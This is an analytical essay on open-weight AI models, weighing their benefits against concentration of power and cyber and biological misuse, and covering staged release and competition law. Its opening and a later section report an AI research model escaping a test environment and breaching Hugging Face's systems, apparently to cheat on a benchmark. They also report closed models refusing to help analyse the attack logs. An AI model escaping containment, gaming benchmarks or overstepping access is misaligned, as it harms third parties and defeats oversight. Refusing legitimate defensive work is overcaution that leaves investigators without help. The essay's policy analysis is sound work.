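In July 2026, open models let Hugging Face investigate an attack without any AI supplier's permission. OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Hugging Face first asked commercial closed models to analyse the logs of the attack. They refused because the material looked like a security risk, so the company used open models on its own machines.

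Researchers who have a model's parameters can measure what happens inside the model and can be sure that nobody changes it between tests. But nobody can read parameters the way a programmer reads source code, so an outsider who has them might still miss a secret loyalty that the developer trained into the model.

Retraining gives users real control over a released model, which they can use well or badly. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The original developers cannot restore the safeguards in those versions.

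Developers can, however, keep some legal control over the models they release. In July 2026, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. Its licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, with exceptions for large businesses (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*). A company that sells access to language models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. Purely internal use is exempt. The licence for the earlier K2 only added a requirement that the largest commercial users display the model's name (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The new condition applies to the large hosting companies, which most people without their own data centres have to rely on.

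A release also leaves out most of what a developer needs to build the next model. Nvidia (2026) lists the size of Kimi K3's training data, and how it was collected and labelled, as undisclosed. Moonshot also keeps its chips and the staff who know which experiments failed. Someone who downloads K3 gets a very good product and can improve it, but does not become a frontier developer.

### Who argues for open weights, and why

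The most prominent recent case for releasing model weights is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Its signatories argue that open weights create competition in chips, clouds and applications as well as in models. A hospital or start-up could adapt an advanced model without paying to train one, and would not be locked into one supplier.

The competition argument is strongest for hosting. If ten companies can run the same model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. An open model may also hold down the price of a closed one that people prefer, because customers could switch. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares this effect to that of generic medicines. Lower prices benefit users but don't give them more influence over what the leading developers build.

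On security, the signatories argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want defenders to have models comparable to attackers'. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but think prohibition is the wrong response. The Fable 5 and Hugging Face incidents support the claim about single points of failure. The letter's analogy with open-source software is weaker. Programmers can often fix a software fault by correcting the line that causes it, but a fault in a model usually has no such line, and users who keep an old copy also keep the fault.

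Twenty-five companies and organisations signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Amazon and AMD are also on Microsoft's longer list, but Anthropic did not sign.

Most of these positions match what the companies sell. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, and Dell sells the servers. Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute whichever model runs on it. Moonshot had unveiled K3 a week before the letter. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that officials in Washington were already talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI. Willison (2026) interprets the letter in *Open letters about AI development* as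 an attempt to prevent such limits, and he considers concern about them reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

Anthropic has an interest too, since it sells closed models and restrictions on open ones would remove some of its competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes both companies warning policymakers about powerful open weights two days before the letter appeared. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say the resulting scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. Anthropic replies that it does not want a ban on open weights and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety testing.

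OpenAI's position is the most puzzling. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within about a week of the K3 announcement, OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". The company then signed the letter. Ball was writing in his own name, and someone can want open models to exist without wanting them to dominate. Still, the signature seems to be poor evidence of what OpenAI will publish.

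Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. A commercial motive may explain what an argument leaves out, though it does not make the argument wrong. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that the letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life without challenging the power of the companies behind it. The signatories ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, but they do not propose that anyone own fewer chips. Much of the public money spent on this would probably go to companies that signed.

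### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them in a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte per parameter. The whole model would take about 1.4 terabytes in that format, but some parts need more precision, so the published files come to 1.56 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 49 cards.

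The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token. It consists partly of 896 sub-networks called experts and selects 16 of them at a time. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

AMD (2026) ran K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, which shows that the model does not depend on Nvidia's chips. Each chip has 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly larger than a gigabyte). The parameters take up 191 gibibytes on each chip, and a single conversation of a million tokens brings the known total to 205. AMD checked that the model worked by testing it on 1,319 mathematics problems, but made no claims about speed.

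A server of this kind costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a university, a medium-sized company or a small state can afford but most individuals cannot. Serving many people takes many more chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to SemiAnalysis. An MI355X performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 64 of them are equivalent to about 160 H100s. OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 11,000 such clusters in December 2025.

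A leader with a quarter of the world's compute does half of all useful work if its models are three times as productive as everyone else's. If someone then publishes an equally productive model and everyone else uses it, the leader's share falls to 25 per cent. If the open model is only 80 per cent as productive as the leader's, the share falls to 29 per cent instead.

An open release can therefore greatly reduce a lead that comes from better models, even if the open model is somewhat worse, but it does not reduce a lead in compute. The five largest American owners together have 71 per cent of the world's compute, and they would still do 71 per cent of the useful work if every model were public. The calculation also assumes that the leader has no better model in reserve, which outsiders cannot check.

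### Why cheaper AI does not close the gap

Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the cost of a given level of performance, but this does not solve the problem of compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained that efficiency gains have both an access effect and a performance effect. More actors can afford a given capability, but every actor, including those with the most compute, can also get more from the compute it already has.

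Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a certain capability takes 100, so only the leader has it. If efficiency improves tenfold, the follower's 10 units can do what 100 did before, and it gains the capability too. But the leader's 1,000 units can now do what 10,000 did, which is still 100 times as much as the follower's, and it may have found new capabilities that nobody else has enough compute for.

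Whether the access effect is enough depends on what the follower needs to do. If a fixed level of AI capability can find and repair the faults in a hospital's software, cheaper AI will eventually protect every hospital. But if the hospital needs AI as capable as the attacker's, it stays behind. The ratio between leader and follower can also change, since distillation helps followers more, while the Transformer gave a bigger saving to developers with more compute. Followers also catch up on any task with a natural ceiling, because the leader cannot improve further once its AI does the task perfectly.

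### Whether the next model will be open

Nobody can withdraw a published model, but it becomes outdated, so broad access can prevent concentration only if developers keep publishing new models. Suppose an open model equals the best closed model today, its developer then stops publishing, and frontier capability doubles every six months. After two years, the open model has a sixteenth of the frontier's capability.

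No law or shared standard requires developers to keep publishing their models' weights. According to the daily.dev page, Meta has stopped publishing the weights of its newest models, and Alibaba increasingly offers its newest models only as a service. This summary is second-hand and dates from around May 2026, and company policies on this change often. Developers that keep publishing weights may also attach stricter terms, as Moonshot did when it changed its licence between K2 and K3.

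Moonshot has a practical reason to publish its model weights. Three days after unveiling K3 on 17 July, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, companies with more chips could serve the customers Moonshot could not, though large companies would need an agreement with Moonshot to do so. This incentive makes Moonshot's openness more dependable than generosity would, but it would weaken if Moonshot obtained enough chips to serve everyone itself.

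Open models may also depend on closed ones through distillation. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Next Web. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about three days in June and 16 in July before Moonshot unveiled K3. That was long enough to collect a lot of output for the last stages of training, but hardly long enough for Fable to have been the basis of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may have learned more from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had already accused it of distilling.

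Nobody outside these companies knows how much worse the best open models would be without distillation. This matters because a closed developer can prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, they will fall behind once a leader stops selling its strongest system, just when others most need an alternative. They will fall behind more slowly if they mostly do their own research, as their large spending on experiments suggests. In their letter, the supporters of open weights defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies only for unlawful forms of it.

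### Spreading compute and training

Publishing models does not redistribute compute, so some governments have tried to provide it themselves. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has piloted a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government machines and on capacity donated by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 performance. Anthropic used about 220 times that much compute in December 2025. Isambard-AI can run many copies of a model like K3, so public compute of this size can let universities use and study open models, but it cannot produce a rival to the next frontier model.

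European plans are more ambitious. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to help finance several AI gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, one gigafactory would have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. Whoever allocates public compute also gains some control over the researchers who use it, although a public body can at least commit to open rules.

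Other groups try to combine chips that many people already own. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training thousands of chips in one building exchange updates after every step. A full update for a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 144 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, let each site train alone for many steps and then exchange only the accumulated changes. Later versions also compress these changes heavily.

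The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The run combined up to 14 machines on three continents, each with eight H100 GPUs. The largest such run known by March 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 8 times as many operations as INTELLECT-1.

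K3 is much larger. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, but if it used 15 trillion, the same rule gives about 20 times as many operations as for Covenant-72B. Participants in these projects also need data-centre hardware, so the method spreads training among organisations with spare servers more than among ordinary people.

There may be enough such servers. Owners outside the five largest American companies have about 29 per cent of the world's AI compute, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Less than a third of that would match what OpenAI used in December 2025. But the leading developers already rent some of these chips, and the owners of the rest have their own uses for them. Getting the owners to commit their chips to one long training run is at least as hard as the engineering.

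The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 with universities and other companies, is trying to share the work of training through its Project Tapestry. A shared project could give every member experience in training a model as well as a copy of it, while a download provides only the copy. But it would need many members. A hundred institutions, each with as many chips as Isambard-AI, would have about 545,000 H100-equivalents in total, somewhat less than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, used in December 2025.

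## Dangerous capabilities in many hands

A balance of power restrains large actors because they have a lot to lose. A government that attacks its equals risks retaliation, and a company that attacks its competitors risks prosecution. These threats do little to deter a person who is willing to die or expects never to be caught. If an AI model lets one such person kill thousands of others, it hardly matters whether the largest company has 20 or 60 per cent of the world's AI capability. And if the model has open weights, its developer cannot withdraw it after the first attack.

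### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make such destruction extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at preventing crimes by individuals and getting states to cooperate.

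One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a city of five million has five people who would, and a balance of power between governments would not protect the city from them.

Nobody knows whether there is a "black ball" among possible inventions, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, and future weapons may have a similar obstacle. AI could increase the danger by speeding up invention and by guiding people through work they could not do alone.

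Stopping every such attack might require watching nearly everyone. Whoever ran that surveillance would then hold the concentrated power, which is the problem Herd raises. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help a tyrant. Supporters of broad access therefore need to show either that defences can keep up with attacks or that much narrower restrictions would be enough.

### When one release is enough

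Well-intentioned people can also cause a disaster. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several actors could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a powerful model, and each honestly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits, and since any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

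If each of 10 holders has a 5 per cent chance of releasing something harmful, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each holder of a dangerous capability independently has a 5 per cent risk of causing serious harm, the risk that at least one does so is about 40 per cent with 10 holders and over 99 per cent with 100. To keep the total risk for 10 holders at 5 per cent, each would need a risk of only about 0.5 per cent. These totals are too high if the holders all rely on the same safety tests, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes. The total for 10 holders would then be closer to 5 per cent than to 40.

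Requiring at least two of the 10 to favour a release would cut the risk from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. But if every holder had a veto, the most pessimistic one could block a release that would have done good.

### Offence and defence

The danger of wide access depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easily attackers can use a technology to do harm compared with how easily defenders can use it to prevent harm. This balance differs between fields.

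In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws and can use the same AI to find them. Once a defender has written a repair, copying it to a million machines takes almost no effort. But Commey points out that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every repair. A repair also doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it, and an attacker may need only one machine without it.

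Defence is harder to copy in biology. A vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before anyone can receive it. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people had already died or would die soon after.

The open-weights letter of July 2026 says that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei disputed this within days in a statement on Anthropic's website, calling the opposite "at least as likely". He worries, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

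Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not prevent misuse, because the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He ranks misuse second among his worries, after the possibility that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. Open weights are irrelevant to that danger, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army.

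Neither the letter's claim nor Amodei's reply is based on measurements of who gains more. Some evidence does exist, and it is better in computer security than in biology.

### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most useful case for the letter's side. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the agents stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

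Closed models refused to analyse this log because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from China. With it they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

Restrictions on closed models slowed Hugging Face's response to the attack, and the company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct it instead. This does not show that open weights help defenders more overall. Hugging Face had already detected the attack with a separate AI-assisted monitoring system. OpenAI later identified the main attacker as an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. The attack happened even though OpenAI had never released that model, and releasing it would not have protected Hugging Face.

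Commey notes that nobody knows how often closed models refuse such work, or how quickly the providers could have made an exception. Providers could create an emergency mode for investigators whose identity they have checked. A company could also keep a private copy of a capable model under licence, without the model being made public. Hugging Face itself says the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises other companies to have a model of their own ready.

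### What open models can attack

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it complied with the company's requests, and that compliance also makes it useful to criminals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested it and other open models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

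One of the tests is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the test on Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was wider on 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 of these tasks, and K3 in none.

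K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the model that Anthropic restricted to trusted organisations in June, using three new simulated networks with stronger security. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, but K3.1 Pro's successes show that it is a serious attacker, and it refused nothing. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, puts the cost of a successful attack at about $42.

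Closed models had advanced further by then. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to solve Zero Energy, the hardest network, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. AISI thinks the lag between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same.

A simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. In The Last Ones, for example, the attacker starts with access to the network, and no defender reacts to alarms. But many real networks are weakly defended, and a lag of four to seven months gives their owners about half a year to prepare for what the strongest closed models can do today.

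### What novices managed in a laboratory

A biological attack also requires practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can supply it. The study gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

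The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

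The result is reassuring about novices in mid-2025, but less so than it appears from the headline numbers. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested only novices. AI might help people with some training more, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. However, some things were easier in the trial than they would be for an attacker, who would have to find the materials and set up a laboratory.

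AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants could use several models over long periods. The review also reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation. If machines take over more of the manual work, the difficulty of laboratory work will protect people less than it did in the trial.

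Open models have weaker safeguards in biology too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models. The most cautious model refused nearly all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused less than half.

### Whom withholding delays

Keeping a model private delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this with three groups. Well-resourced attackers, such as states and organised criminals, have several routes to a substitute. Defenders often have fewer because they have less money and face more legal limits. Casual attackers mostly wait for a public release.

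Let λ be the rate at which a group obtains a good enough substitute while the model stays private, and let q be how much the model would add to what the group can do. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model at the start therefore adds, on average,

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at time t. If q is the same for everyone, publication adds most to the group with the slowest route to a substitute, which is also the group that withholding delays most. Withholding therefore delays attackers more than defenders only when the attackers are slower to find substitutes.

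In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers would find a substitute for the model faster than defenders would (λ = 0.95 against 0.70), and the model is more useful to them (q = 1.10 against 0.95). After a year, publication has added about 0.43 to the attackers and 0.47 to the defenders. This slightly favours the defenders, but small changes can reverse it. If the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, publication can add more to the attackers even when they would have found a substitute four times as fast. Casual attackers, whose λ is close to zero, gain almost the full q.

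A unit of capability may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's, so these quantities alone do not show which policy is best. Commey therefore calculates the net benefit to society by adding up the benefits of access, subtracting the harm from attacks and the expected loss from being unable to recall the model, and giving less weight to later years. In this calculation, harm grows more than proportionally with the attackers' lead. The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

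| Policy | Total at baseline | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards are worth building into a model even though experts can remove them, because they deter some casual attackers. The amount of casual misuse largely determines whether a developer should keep control permanently. Permanent control is best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest quarter.

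The percentages in the last column depend on ranges that Commey chose to illustrate the argument, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control is best almost as often (32.3 per cent) as open weights with safeguards (33.4 per cent). The model also discounts the future at 35 per cent a year, so harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today, which is hard to defend if the harm is a pandemic.

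A developer's power over everyone else enters the calculation only as part of a penalty for failures of controlled systems, and the baseline sets that penalty to zero. As the penalty rises from the lowest to the highest quarter of its range, the share of combinations in which permanent control is best falls from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent. Concern about concentration is therefore a reason to favour release somewhat more than the baseline results suggest.

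The case for withholding dangerous capabilities seems much stronger in biology than in computer security. Many thousands of organisations need to defend their software, and determined hackers will soon have an open model anyway. In biology, far fewer people need help with dangerous viruses to protect the public, so a developer could plausibly check who they are. A single casual attacker could also do far more damage there than in computer security.

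### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin would rather change the offence-defence balance than limit who has the technology. In a 2023 essay he called this approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Examples are better ventilation and air filtering against airborne disease, early detection of outbreaks, and software mathematically proven to be secure.

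Defenses such as clean air and secure software fit a balance of power better than any other remedy here. Clean air protects people from attackers nobody has identified, and it needs no surveillance. Secure software also makes it harder for a leading company or government to break into everyone else's systems.

The weakness of d/acc is that defences can be slow to build. Fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take many years, while open models follow closed ones within months. Someone also has to pay for defences that mostly benefit other people. In software, the US government has started a clearing house called Gold Eagle to sort flaws found by AI and pass them to defenders. Commey notes that its announcement in July 2026 gave no figures for flaws repaired. Buterin himself doubted in 2025 that d/acc would be enough if superintelligence came soon, and suggested preparing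 a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 per cent or more for a year or two.

### A head start for defenders

Staged release is meant to provide some of that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It called the programme Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, followed about two months later.

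A head start is useful only if the chosen defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the exclusive period lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is again the attackers' rate. With the baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, two months give a 32 per cent chance and a year gives 70 per cent. If defenders are slow and attackers fast (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), the chance is about 11 per cent however long the model stays private. The rates are illustrative, but the comparison shows why the speed of repairs matters more than the length of the delay.

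Fable 5 had safeguards, so the end of the exclusive period did not give everyone the full hacking ability. Everyone came closer to having it in November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Defenders in Glasswing therefore had about seven months with a strong model before then, but other defenders had less time with one, and some never had one.

Staged release also concentrates capability while it lasts. Only the developer and a few partners it chooses have the best model, and everyone else depends on them to use it well. How much this matters depends on the pace of progress. A leader with a quarter of the world's compute and models two months ahead of everyone else's would do 27 per cent of all useful work if capability doubled every year, but 57 per cent if it doubled every month. A delay that is harmless today could therefore give one company a majority of useful work during an intelligence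 explosion.

Developers also have a commercial reason to extend the delay, since a restricted model keeps customers dependent on them. Setting a fixed end date and having someone other than the developer choose the recipients would reduce this problem. So would including the maintainers of widely used free software, who protect many others but have little money.

### Openness that depends on capability

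A third approach is to publish models that are safe enough and hold back the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness, in which developers publish more as they show that the risks are under control. Most models could stay open under such a rule. However, Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A voluntary rule therefore fails if even one developer ignores it, which is why Amodei thinks testing would have to include China.

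Developers can also try to remove only the dangerous abilities. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI still found that the model matched Mythos 5. The reduction may have made the model less dangerous, but it did not make it harmless.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because a user cannot easily restore knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained this way lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when it was supplied, for example through a search tool. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well in open protein models, though further training might undo it. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can write and repair software already has most of the knowledge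 needed to attack software.

If the rule works, it keeps open models behind the frontier in the abilities that matter most for resisting a dominant actor. That may be acceptable for pandemic weapons, which nobody needs in order to restrain a company. It is a much more serious drawback in cyber defence, where the public would depend on whoever holds the strongest closed models.

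## Competition law and rules that force sharing

If the strongest models stay closed, governments can still use competition law (called antitrust in the United States) against the companies that hold them. Authorities can block mergers, punish conduct that shuts out rivals, break companies up and order them to deal with others. Courts today use this law mainly to protect customers from high prices, poor products and lack of choice, so it applies to a powerful AI company only when its power affects a market.

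### Mergers and partnerships

Under merger control rules, an authority can block a deal or attach conditions to it if it would substantially reduce competition. The rules apply when the deal passes a size test and gives one company control of another or, in some countries, significant influence over it. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

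A merger between companies with market shares of a and b per cent raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by 2ab. The 2023 US merger guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to the index and leaves it above 1,800. If the five leading developers' shares of compute were market shares, any merger among them would meet this test. Even a merger of Meta and SpaceXAI, with 16 and 10 per cent, would add 320 points. But merger authorities would have no power to stop OpenAI from going from 28 to 60 per cent just by acquiring more chips.

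AI companies have also found ways to combine without merging. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company. Cloud companies have invested billions in developers that then rent their chips. Between September 2024 and March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled on four of these deals and allowed them all.

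| Deal | What the CMA concluded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | A merger in substance, but no realistic threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Below the size thresholds |
| Google and Anthropic | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had influence from 2019, but had not since gained control |

The European Commission dropped the Inflection case after the EU's highest court ruled that it could not take over cases from national authorities that had no power to review them. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that cloud companies investing in AI developers had obtained shares of the developers' revenue, some rights to be consulted, and commitments to spend much of the invested money on the investor's own cloud.

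### Abuse of dominance

A dominant company breaks the law if it uses its position to exclude rivals. EU courts normally presume dominance when a company has at least half of a market, measured by sales of one product. American courts usually require a higher share. They also distinguish unlawful monopolies from those a company wins with a better product, so building the best model is not an offence, however far ahead it puts the developer.

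A court that finds a company has abused its market power can order far-reaching remedies. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. The judge also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini app, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

The government had filed that case in October 2020. If AI capability doubles every six months, it grows about 900-fold in the time between the complaint and the remedy. Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Baer used to run the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission.

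Competition authorities can act faster by issuing temporary orders before an investigation ends. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority, which was investigating Meta, ordered it to suspend a policy that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. Such orders protect rivals' access to customers but do not give those rivals better models or more chips.

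### Separating chips, cloud and models

A government can also forbid a company from operating at two levels of an industry. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could overcharge other mines for transport. In AI, Google designs chips, rents them out, builds models and has invested in Anthropic, a competitor that rents its chips. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win in AI because demand for models creates demand for their cloud services.

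Separating cloud companies from AI developers would remove a cloud owner's reason to favour its own models, but it would do less to spread capability overall. If Google had to spin off Google DeepMind, the cloud company would still own a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Google DeepMind would rent compute, as OpenAI does. Neither company's share of its own market, compute or models, would shrink. However, nobody could direct both companies at once, which matters most if an owner might take its chips back for its own use.

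The US Justice Department asked the judge in the Google search case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. The department withdrew the request in March 2025, citing a risk of unintended consequences. Separating a developer from its backer can weaken the developer and so reduce the number of strong actors.

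### Interoperability and access to compute

Interoperability duties require a company to make its products work with those of others, so that customers can leave. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider each year, and that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market. It recommended investigating both under a newer law that lets it set rules for powerful firms before they commit any abuse. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether to impose similar duties on Amazon and Microsoft under its Digital Markets Act, although neither company's cloud service met the Act's numerical thresholds.

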